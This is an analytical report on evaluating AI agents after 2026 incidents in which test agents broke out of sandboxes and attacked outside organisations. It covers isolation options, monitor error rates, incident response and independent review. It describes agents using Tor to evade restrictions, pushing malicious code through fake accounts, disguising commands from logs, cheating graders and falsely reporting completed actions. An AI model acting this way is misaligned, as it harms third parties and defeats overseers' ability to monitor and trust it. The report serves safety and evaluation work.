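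AISI had also promised an audit of its past tests for similar behaviour and an independent review. In August, the audit was under way and AISI was discussing the scope of the review with METR. By 26 October, AISI had not posted results from either on its blog. The audit matters because internet access had been standard in these tests, and AISI noticed this case only after one agent produced unusual traffic.

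### Options between open and sealed

An evaluator has four main ways to give an agent some of the benefits of the internet without an unrestricted connection, and can combine them.

| Option | What the agent gets | What the test preserves | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | A live connection to chosen sites | Current software and documentation from those sites | Anything the designer did not think to list |
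| Monitored gateway | A live connection through a server that inspects requests and blocks some of them | Open-ended searching and reading | Posting, registering and other contact that the gateway blocks |
| Stored copy | Saved versions of chosen pages and software | Real content that is identical in every run | New material and any contact with live services |
| Simulated internet | Invented sites, services and people that respond to the agent | Interaction, including attempts at deception, without real victims | Much of the detail of the real internet, and possibly the agent's belief that it is real |

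An allowlist is probably the simplest control to set up, but it might not have prevented AISI's incident. The worst activity took place on GitHub, one of the first sites a designer would allow because agents get much of their software there. An allowlist that lets an agent download programs from GitHub would also let it press a stranger there to accept malicious code.

A monitored gateway can make that distinction. It could let the agent download from GitHub but stop it from opening an account, proposing a change or sending a message. Those rules would have blocked much of what AISI found. The gateway has to read encrypted traffic to apply them, and the evaluator has to block any route around it. Some software will not work with this setup, and an agent may notice the unusual security certificates and conclude that it is in a simulation. Because the connection is still live, even a request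 to read a page can disrupt a badly built website, and the agent can look for flaws in the gateway, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service.

With a stored copy, the agent cannot contact outsiders, provided that the server holding the copy has no live connection. If the copy is also read-only, one agent cannot leave anything there for the next, which keeps the runs independent. The evaluator can also remove published answers from the copy. But if the copy lacks a program the agent needs, the agent's score reflects that gap as well as its ability. Trial runs with a weaker model would help to find such gaps, although a stronger model may need different tools.

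OpenAI has adopted this approach for its most advanced models. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes an "offline world" for training and testing them. OpenAI's models attacked the new boundaries and found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI also admits that it cannot yet completely disconnect its infrastructure from the internet, according to *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* (גינזבורג, 2026) on the Israeli news site Ynet.

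Evaluators can safely observe whether an agent will deceive people only on a simulated internet. AISI reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Work by Järviniemi and colleagues weakens the usual objection that the model may have known nobody was real, because Mythos 5 had reasoned in the same way when its targets were real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, since an agent that suspects a test may be more careful than usual.

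For a test like AISI's, a stored copy of common tools and simulated people would probably have served both purposes of the open internet connection. This setup would have taken more work to build and might have lacked a tool that an agent needed.

### Whether offline tests understate the risk

After the summer's incidents, security specialists disagreed about whether to put test sandboxes online. In TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026), Irregular's Dan Lahav argued that testers need to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". An agent with internet access can look up a newly published flaw, download the right tool and find out who works at the target. If a sealed test prevents this, the score may understate the agent's abilities, and the developer may release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs. In a safety test,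 underestimating an agent's abilities is usually a worse error than overestimating them.

The AISI incident gives this argument some support. The institute had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. A sealed range containing only machines would not have revealed that an agent might invent people to pressure a maintainer.

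TNW points out that Lahav has a stake in the matter, because Irregular's own misconfigurations had let models reach the internet. His argument still deserves an answer. Much of what attackers get from the internet is information and software, which evaluators can copy. Evaluators cannot copy other people or the systems those people run, but they have no right to experiment on either without consent. AISI discovered Mythos 5's behaviour on the live internet, but its researchers later reproduced much of it in simulation.

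Internet access can also make a score too high. Agents with internet access have found published answers and reused one another's work, neither of which shows that a model could carry out a new attack by itself. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that an online score is correct and an offline score is too low.

Evaluators could measure part of the difference by running the same tasks on a sealed machine with no web content, then with a small stored copy of the web, and then with a larger one. If the score stops rising as the copy grows, live access to more information would probably add little. If the score is still rising, the evaluator can report it as a lower bound, as OpenAI recommends when a larger budget would still improve the result. Nobody quoted in TNW's account of the debate offers such a comparison.

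The target also affects how realistic a test is. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, has stronger security controls than the network that Claude Mythos Preview took over in the spring, and AISI did not plant a route into it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed on it, according to AISI, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time. Evaluators can learn a great deal by building better targets, whether or not they allow internet access.

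Some questions may still require a live connection, such as whether an agent can set up and maintain a server with a real hosting company. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to work out in advance how agents could misuse their network access. For AISI's test, this might have identified contact with strangers as a risk before the first run. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI has said it will assess evaluators' requests for internet access, so an evaluator testing its models may also need its approval. OpenAI could then object to a test, but the people an agent might contact would still have no say. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. To meet that standard, an evaluator would connect an agent only to services whose owners have agreed to the test and would block everything else.

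## Highest capability and ordinary use: what each kind of test shows

Evaluators use a capability-ceiling test to learn what a determined attacker could get out of a model. They give the model strong tools, a large budget and often no safeguards. To learn how the model will treat ordinary customers, they use a deployment-condition test, with the same safeguards, tools and permissions those customers would have. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a capability-ceiling test. OpenAI had left out its production classifiers to estimate the models' maximum hacking ability.

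| | Capability-ceiling test | Deployment-condition test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Often a variant that rarely refuses, or an unreleased model | The version customers get, with its standing instructions |
| Tools | Whatever a skilled attacker could assemble | The tools and permissions in the product |
| Budget | As much as the evaluator can afford, with many attempts | What a customer would normally spend, often on one attempt |
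| Safeguards | Often off | On, with the product's settings |
| Users | Usually nobody after the first instruction | Real or simulated people who answer, insist and make mistakes |
| What the result supports | The model can do at least this much with this set-up | Agents behave this way, about this often, in situations like these |

A test of an agent's highest capability supports conclusions about ordinary use only when the agent scores low. A model that fails with excellent tools and an ample budget will probably fail with less, so evaluators can use the failure to rule out some dangers. A high score does not show how often the model would harm a customer who isn't trying to attack anyone. Good behaviour in a product does not show that the agent's highest capability is low, because a filter may have stopped the agent, and anyone who gets past the filter can use the capability it was blocking.

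The same setting can also cause a different problem in each kind of test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses token limits as an example. If a limit cuts off an agent that would have succeeded, a test of highest capability underestimates the model. In a test of ordinary use, the score is correct for that limit but may not apply to customers with a different one.

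### How far a ceiling depends on the set-up

OpenAI cites a gain of up to 59% on AISI's cyber ranges when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. AISI scores The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated corporate network, by the average share of steps a model completes. A model could therefore improve by 59%, from 10 steps to about 16, without ever taking over the whole network.

The institute's own researchers have since studied the effect of token budgets on up to 12 models across seven benchmarks, with at least five attempts per task (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). They counted a model as still improving if, at its rate of progress near the token limit, a tenfold larger budget would add at least one percentage point to its score. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.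 The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stopped improving, apparently because it could get no further, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off at a high score. On a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

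The benefit of a larger token budget varies by benchmark and model. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, almost doubling the usual budget added 0.3 percentage points. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, a tenfold increase added about 12 points on average, but the gain differed widely between models. Evaluators therefore can't correct a low-budget score with a standard multiplier.

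Feedback also affects scores. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and, in some runs, told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The feedback is realistic for hacking, since an attacker usually learns whether a break-in worked, but a customer with a medical question has no such signal. The main scores also gave credit if any of a model's answers was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, which is closer to ordinary use, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On the medical benchmark, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

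The highest measured capability can also change between versions of the same product. According to UK AISI, a later version of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. Ten attempts per version are too few to prove an improvement from this range alone, because two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. But the later version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before.

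*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, suggests that capture-the-flag exercises may soon no longer separate strong models. The study calls for tests with defenders who can detect and counter an attack, although these cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill. AISI has met a related problem in estimating how long a hacking task models can complete. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI said that without its token limit, success rates would be too high for a reliable estimate. The estimates are useful for following a trend, but because of the limit they don't show the most a model can do.

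### Cheating and the time horizon

METR's time horizons show how much an agent's highest measured capability can depend on how evaluators treat cheating. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It chooses a harness using a small set of practice tasks, then runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred other tasks. Programs and people look for cheating, and several reviewers check the suspicious runs before METR finalizes the scores.

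METR then fits a curve to the results. In its usual form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the time horizon and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A strong model succeeds at nearly all the short tasks, so the estimate of its time horizon depends heavily on a few long ones, and cheating on those can change the estimate by many hours.

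This is how excluding cheating could cut GPT-5.4's estimate from about 13 hours to about 6. OpenAI's account of the change gives no error range for either figure. For the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's standard estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. METR considers anything above 16 hours, which includes much of that interval, unreliable with its current tasks. If the uncertainty for GPT-5.4 was similar, it was as large as the correction. The correction was still necessary because uncorrected cheating always raises the estimate, whereas random error can raise or lower it.

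Whether cheating counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. In a ceiling test, an agent that copies a hidden answer has not shown that it can do the task, though it may have shown some skill at breaking into the grader. In a deployment-condition test, the rate of cheating is itself a result, because a customer who asks for working code does not want code that passes the checks without working. That rate also depends on the set-up. METR found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, but believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

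### What a ceiling test leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear goals that a program can check. Paid work is usually messier, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark built from companies' own tasks, describes loosely worded requests, information scattered across documents and unwritten constraints. In its survey of 27 companies with AI products, 63% had little confidence that a model update improved the product.

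*RealClawBench* (2026) compares agent benchmarks with 76,155 real sessions of the open-source agent OpenClaw. Many benchmarks contain too few requests that depend on a user's files or the current state of the user's machine. This matters for safety because an agent with access to someone's files can delete or disclose them.

Hacking tests are especially poor evidence of how an agent treats private information. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent is supposed to take every password it finds, so its score cannot show whether it would leave a customer's password alone. These exercises also usually lack a user who changes an instruction halfway through, or a colleague who should see only part of a document. Unless the designers included a web page with malicious instructions hidden in it, a good score does not show that the agent would ignore such instructions.

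The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

### The Singapore and Korea study of data leaks

In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea reported a test of AI agents doing ordinary office work. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues gave three unnamed models 12 jobs, such as welcoming new staff, handling refunds and booking flights. No attacker took part, but the agents always had access to private information. In one job, the agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting included a reminder, meant only for the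 agent's own side, to consider suing the other company.

Each institute built its own environment and ran each model ten times on each job, for 720 runs in total. A fourth model played the user and judged the transcripts, using 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per job. Some criteria covered whether the agent did the work correctly, and others whether it handled the data safely. If an agent never sent an email, the judge marked the criterion about leaks in that email as not applicable, so that agents did not earn safety marks by failing early.

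The agents met 74 to 94% of the individual criteria for correctness and 80 to 100% of those for safety, depending on the model, the institute and the set of jobs. But they met all the criteria in only 15.0 to 58.3% of runs. Agents that did a job correctly did not always do it safely. When a pushy customer demanded a supplier's name and prices in Singapore's runs, two models completed the job correctly every time but never handled the data entirely safely. Both would have received full marks on a test that scored only the finished work.

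The transcripts also showed agents misreporting what they had done. One agent reasoned that it must not tell a customer about internal warnings on the customer's account, but listed them in its reply and then recorded that it had kept them secret. Another clicked a payment button, said a confirmation page had appeared when it had not, and added two flights to a real calendar. An evaluator who relied on the agents' own reports would have missed both failures.

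Despite the researchers' efforts to make the tests realistic, the simulated users remained a weakness. When an agent said that it could not find a booking confirmation, the model playing the user invented a reservation number and flight times, and the agent carried on as if they were real. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user began to act as the assistant. Simulated users also distorted results in an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, described in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which compared simulated customers with real people in four countries. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones.

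The environment had an even larger effect. On the six jobs that Singapore designed, one model met every criterion in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's environment and 35.0% in Korea's, with the same criteria and judging model. A score measured under deployment conditions therefore needs as full a description of its set-up as a score for highest capability does.

Automated judges agreed with people more often than in the Network's joint exercise a year earlier, when the two disagreed about a quarter of the time. In a sample of a tenth of the runs, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 99.3% of Singapore's criteria and 95.6% of Korea's. Narrow factual criteria probably helped, because "No API keys were disclosed in any email" is easier to check than a general question about sensitive information.

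Most of the tools ran on local copies, but the institutes could not easily reproduce the messaging service Slack, so they connected agents to a real workspace. Tests of ordinary work therefore need a defined scope and containment, even when nobody asks the agent to attack anything. The study deliberately left out hostile content, and none of its 12 jobs centred on a user who reverses an instruction, so its failure rates cover neither situation.

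### When an agent suspects a test

Some agents in the flight-booking job wrote that they were in a simulation. This is evaluation awareness, a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. After a card error, one agent decided that the website was a demonstration and looked for a test payment button. Another could not open the booking site, so it made up a reservation.

An agent's belief that it is being tested can distort both kinds of test. In a test of highest capability, an agent may hold back if it expects a high score to have bad consequences, so the test underestimates what it can do. In a test of ordinary use, an agent may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks the people it is dealing with aren't real.

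Apollo Research's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5 shows how hard it is to separate these effects. OpenAI reports that the model scored between 99.6% and 100%, although Apollo had given it a reason to score badly. Apollo found signs of suspicion in 52% of the samples with this incentive and in none of the comparison samples without it. The contrast suggests that the incentive, which Apollo needs in order to learn whether the model will hold back, also made the model suspect a test.

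For a ceiling test, the result is fairly reassuring, because the model answered almost everything correctly despite its suspicions. But a model that recognises a test for deliberate underperformance could answer correctly just to pass, and its answers would then reveal little about its honesty in ordinary use. The 52% also counts only the suspicions the model wrote down, and models do not write down everything that influences them.

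Models that try to game a test can also misjudge what it measures. In another Apollo test, a model was completely wrong about this in about 70% of the samples where it tried to game the assessment, according to the news site Forkast. When this happens, an evaluator cannot simply work out what the model would have gained by cheating and adjust the score.

Training may make the problem worse. Anthropic says that many of its training environments are simulations, which could bias a model towards assuming that it is in one whenever it is unsure. When Anthropic recreated its incidents in simulation, Claude Mythos 5 described the whole environment or the people in it as fake in every run where it did something severely harmful. The model was right in those runs, so they don't show on their own how it would treat real people. The original incidents showed that it could also wrongly reach this conclusion.

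One remedy is to build tests from real use. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations between customers and an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the final reply. OpenAI acknowledges that customers' requests change over time and that the full context is difficult to recreate. The method is also limited for agents, because one reply does not show what an agent would do after its first action changed something.

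An evaluator who builds an environment from scratch can check whether it looks real by giving a model a mix of test transcripts and real sessions and asking it to tell them apart. If the model does no better than chance, the test contains no obvious clue that it is a test, though there may still be clues that only appear during a long run.

### Would ordinary safeguards have stopped the incidents?

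OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that the protections in their products would have prevented much of the harm in their incidents. Ceiling tests run without many of these protections by design, so the argument does little to show that such tests are safe. But it matters to customers, who might otherwise assume that the agents they use would behave the same way.

OpenAI came close to testing one model under both conditions. After the Hugging Face attack, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate "can drop over 100x" when the model runs in ChatGPT's ordinary harness with its usual standing instructions. OpenAI also ran its automatic review system on transcripts from the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

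OpenAI's post does not give the starting rate for the hundredfold drop, the number of runs or the separate effects of the harness and the instructions. If the rate fell from 50% to 0.5%, one attempt at each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks would still produce four or five attacks on average. The post's use of "can" also suggests that the drop was smaller in some versions of the test.

Anthropic applied its safeguards to transcripts of its three original incidents. All the cyber classifiers it tried would have stopped every session within the first 7,000 tokens, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic showed the classifiers only the models' actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session.

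This is good evidence that a customer could not easily have used those products for the same attack. But the classifiers also flagged many turns before the models reached the public internet, so they would have prevented the harm by stopping the exercise itself.

Anthropic's auto mode checks an agent's proposed actions in the coding product Claude Code and blocks those that look dangerous or contrary to what the user wants. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the unreleased research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's attack on outsiders looked too much like a normal exercise, which auto mode has instructions to allow.

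A transcript also cannot show what an agent would have done after the first block. Anthropic restarted a few runs from that point. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route and was blocked again. Anthropic ran too few of these trials to estimate how often Mythos 5 would eventually succeed.

Stronger evidence would come from running each incident's scenario from the beginning in a sealed environment with simulated outsiders. The evaluator would test the same model with all safeguards off, with each one on separately, and with all of them on. The evaluator would mainly measure whether the agent harmed an outsider, because a safeguard can raise many flags and still let through the action that causes the harm. The evaluator would also count how often the safeguards blocked permitted work, and repeat the trials with agents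 that look for ways around a block.

The number of runs limits what such a test could establish. If an evaluator sees no harm in *n* independent runs, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Three hundred clean runs would therefore support a claim that harm occurs in fewer than 1% of runs. The evaluator would need about 30,000 clean runs to show a rate below one in 10,000. Irregular says incidents were roughly that rare in its advanced simulations. An outside evaluator would also need the developer's full production safeguards and a way to switch each one on and off separately, whereas evaluators of dangerous abilities usually ask only for the safeguards to be removed.

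## Watching a run, stopping it and reporting a failure

An evaluator that switches off a model's safeguards needs another way to notice when the agent leaves the test's scope. This is hard in a hacking test because the agent may use the same commands against the simulated company and a real one.

According to Irregular, existing monitoring tools and most classifiers flag most of a model's legitimate attacks as problems. A better monitor would need information about how each test works, including which machines belong to it and which passwords the designers planted. Irregular also says the forbidden behaviour occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The seven runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a reviewer who sampled only the first hour of each could easily have missed the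 break-ins.

### Why most alarms are false

Anthropic's July count was six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Suppose a monitor checking those runs flags 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. These rates are invented, but they would be respectable for such a hard task. On average, the monitor would catch 5.7 of the six bad runs and raise about 1,410 false alarms, so only about one flag in 250 would point to a bad run. At half an hour per flag, one person would need roughly 700 hours to check them all.

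Half of a monitor's flags are real when it raises as many false alarms as true ones. If *p* is the share of runs that are bad, *s* the share of bad runs that the monitor catches and *f* the share of good runs that it wrongly flags, this happens when *f* = *sp*/(1 − *p*). With Anthropic's figures, *f* is about 0.004%, or one false alarm in every 25,000 good runs. If the monitor judges each turn separately and a run has 300 turns, it can wrongly flag only about one turn in 7 million.

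A second stage of review would leave few enough flagged runs for one person to check in about ten hours. If a second monitor with the same error rates examines only the runs flagged by the first, about 5.4 bad runs and 14 good ones remain flagged, so more than a quarter of the flags are correct. But the chance of missing any given bad run rises from 5% to nearly 10%.

That calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. They caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A second monitor that read the same reasoning might make the same mistake.

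The commands in a transcript can also mislead. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Greenblatt and two METR researchers found that agents had learned to run a different command from the one they appeared to run. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small substitutions like this. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different records, but it would be safer for the second stage to use evidence the agent cannot write to, such as network traffic recorded outside its machine.

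Anthropic widened its search after July and ran it in two stages. The first stage scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, many unrelated to hacking, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that the first stage had flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

The first stage checked whether the agent had touched anything outside the test, which is a simpler question than whether an attack was legitimate. A test without internet access is easier to contain, and it is also easier to monitor because any outside connection deserves attention. When the agent is allowed online, the same connection may be routine.

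The value of a monitor also depends on how common bad runs are. In AISI's July test, agents left their scope in 10 of 122 runs. The same imaginary monitor would have raised nine or ten true alarms there and about one false alarm. Evaluators choosing a monitor therefore need to estimate the rate of bad runs in their own kind of test, and past counts may be too low. Anthropic's July search, which relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and the missing set contained the January incident.

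### How each failure came to light

At all three organisations, the first evidence that their agents had harmed or targeted outsiders came from something other than a dedicated test monitor. At AISI, general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found its malicious proposal to the open-source project.

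OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review old transcripts. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and identified the first three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing, and without the review they might never have known that an AI model had been in their systems.

OpenAI needed help from Hugging Face, the victim, to understand what had happened. It contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems led staff to a store of stolen credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

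The table gives the time from the first known harmful action to each later step. For Anthropic's first three incidents, the time is measured from the earliest one, for which Anthropic gives only the month, April.

| Incident | First action | Detection | Shutdown of the tests | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July | 3 days | 3 days, within an hour of the alert | Within 10 days | 10 days |
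| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 8 days | 8 to 9 days | 9 days | 10 days |
| Anthropic, first three | April | 12 to 16 weeks | 12 to 16 weeks | 13 to 17 weeks | 13 to 17 weeks |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | 6 to 8 months | About 6 months | By publication | 7 to 8 months |

The length of each delay depends on when the count starts. OpenAI's delay would be much longer if counted from 13 May, when an agent in a training run tried to find a file with a Hugging Face user's exposed login token. OpenAI's shutdown came about a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. At Anthropic, the harmful runs had ended long before anyone stopped the tests, and Anthropic did not yet know about the January incident when the general halt began on 23 July.

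AISI's three days are the best result in the table, but its agents contacted strangers throughout that time. The activity in its test and the attack on Hugging Face both began on a Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Evaluators who leave agents running over a weekend need the same cover.

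Once staff understood what had happened, all three organisations acted fairly quickly. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and published a day later. Anthropic wrote to the affected organisations three days after identifying the first incidents. Most of the delay came before detection, so live monitoring would have helped the victims much more than faster reporting alone.

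### Stopping an agent in time

Monitoring helps only if staff act on its alerts. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged a suspicious test, but on-call staff let the test continue. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' message board or understand its importance.

OpenAI has since set its most severe alerts to page someone at any hour. It now expects the responders to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI was also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answered.

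This rule makes sense even when most alarms are false. In the worked example, pausing every flagged run would interrupt about 1% of all runs, and an evaluator that freezes the machine can resume a harmless run later. The evaluator would need stronger evidence before telling a company that an agent had broken into its systems, because 249 of every 250 warnings based on an alarm alone would be wrong.

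Even a response within half an hour can be too slow. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, one of Hugging Face's servers returned its internal settings to an agent. By 05:04, credentials from Hugging Face were on the agents' message board, where any agent could use them. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide what to do. A response that used the full hour would take more than twice as long as the agents took to share the credentials.

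OpenAI says its current monitor would have caught earlier activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, an hour would have been ample time to respond. An alarm on the first step outside the sandbox gives responders more time than an alarm on the attack that follows.

A monitor that blocks an action before it happens avoids the delay altogether. After its incident, AISI introduced live monitoring intended to flag or block out-of-scope actions as agents attempted them. Anthropic reports that its live blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, but it tested them on cases it already understood, so the results are little evidence of how often they would interrupt 141,000 ordinary runs. A wrongly blocked command could also lower the agent's score, so evaluators should record each block and check whether it changed the result.

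Large organisations also need to be able to stop many agents at once. In August, OpenAI was still building a tool to find and halt tests by type, task or agent. By November, it had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk*. That figure excludes the time needed to notice the problem and decide to stop the job.

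A fast halt also works only on jobs the operator knows about. By 23 July, staff had reported that all jobs using the research model's family were shut down, but OpenAI later found another version still in use and stopped it on 29 July.

Stopping a model's output does not remove what it has left on other machines. One of OpenAI's agents put a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. That script would have done little without an agent to write instructions, but a different program could have kept working on its own. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created and disabled 311 repositories the models had used for messages. Responders need a list of every account, program and credential an agent has touched, which they can compile quickly only if the evaluator recorded them during the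 run.

Third-party tests are harder to monitor because the developer and the evaluator see different evidence. The developer's servers produce the model's output, while the evaluator can watch the network around the agent's machine. If the evaluator wants to keep its tasks secret and has asked the developer not to log the test, the developer may be unable to monitor the model at all. Either organisation can stop a run by itself, the developer by cutting off the model and the evaluator by cutting off the machine, and neither should have to wait for the other's permission.

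### What outside reviewers could see

After an incident, the organisation that ran the test holds most of the evidence and has a stake in how the incident is described. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and, for the worst ones, to investigate the motives behind the behaviour and how those motives arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers do the investigations, or at least review them.

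OpenAI's incident produced the fullest outside review so far. Greenblatt and the two METR researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back to resolve questions and gave them more complete data. They read about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. This was too much for three people, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

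Their report, published on 26 August, estimates that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. It concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. OpenAI's own report puts more emphasis on agents searching for solutions online. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' interest in the scorer. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined anyway.

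The terms limited what the reviewers could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI restricted them to events between 7 and 13 July. The reviewers give a starting date of 26 June, though almost all their transcripts came from 7 July or later. Either way, the scope left out the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. The reviewers therefore could not judge whether OpenAI had responded well.

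OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' raw reasoning. The reviewers say they were also aware that a report like theirs might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. This suggests that a reviewer can feel pressure from a company even when it isn't paying for the work. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the attack, but it describes CrowdStrike as an adviser, while METR and Redwood were to make a third-party assessment.

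METR's agreement with Anthropic looks stronger. It lasts eight weeks, can be extended if both sides agree, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators. If the work began when Anthropic announced it on 9 September, the first eight weeks ended in early November. METR does not seem to have published any findings on the incidents by early December. Its planned review of AISI's incident had not appeared on the institute's blog by late October either.

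Two other METR reviews show how quickly such terms can change. Both concern Anthropic's August assessment of the risks from its models, not the break-ins. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication but did neither.

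Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The company could redact this information, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any conclusion depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but differed from Anthropic in thinking that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

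*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers would get access to Anthropic's internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Such access makes it harder for a company to choose which evidence reviewers see. It also makes the reviewers more dependent on a relationship the company can end.

METR (2026) announced in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and it promised a fuller account. Anthropic's first scan missed an incident, so METR's result is provisional.

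### Sharing transcripts without exposing the victims

Anthropic published a lightly redacted transcript of Mythos 5 uploading its malicious package. It withheld the other transcripts in July to protect the affected organisations.

A transcript lets outsiders check a company's interpretation of its own model. Anthropic changed its mind about what its models had believed, and anyone with the Mythos 5 transcript can examine the evidence and reach a different view. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

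A transcript of a successful break-in shows readers how to repeat it. It may name the victim, describe the weakness and contain working passwords or private data, so publishing it could harm the victim again.

Redaction helps, but it can remove the evidence readers most need. To judge whether a model had enough information to identify a company as real, readers have to see that information, which may include the company's name, web address and customer records. An editor can replace each name with a consistent label and note what kind of evidence was removed, such as a business registration, but readers then have to trust the editor's description.

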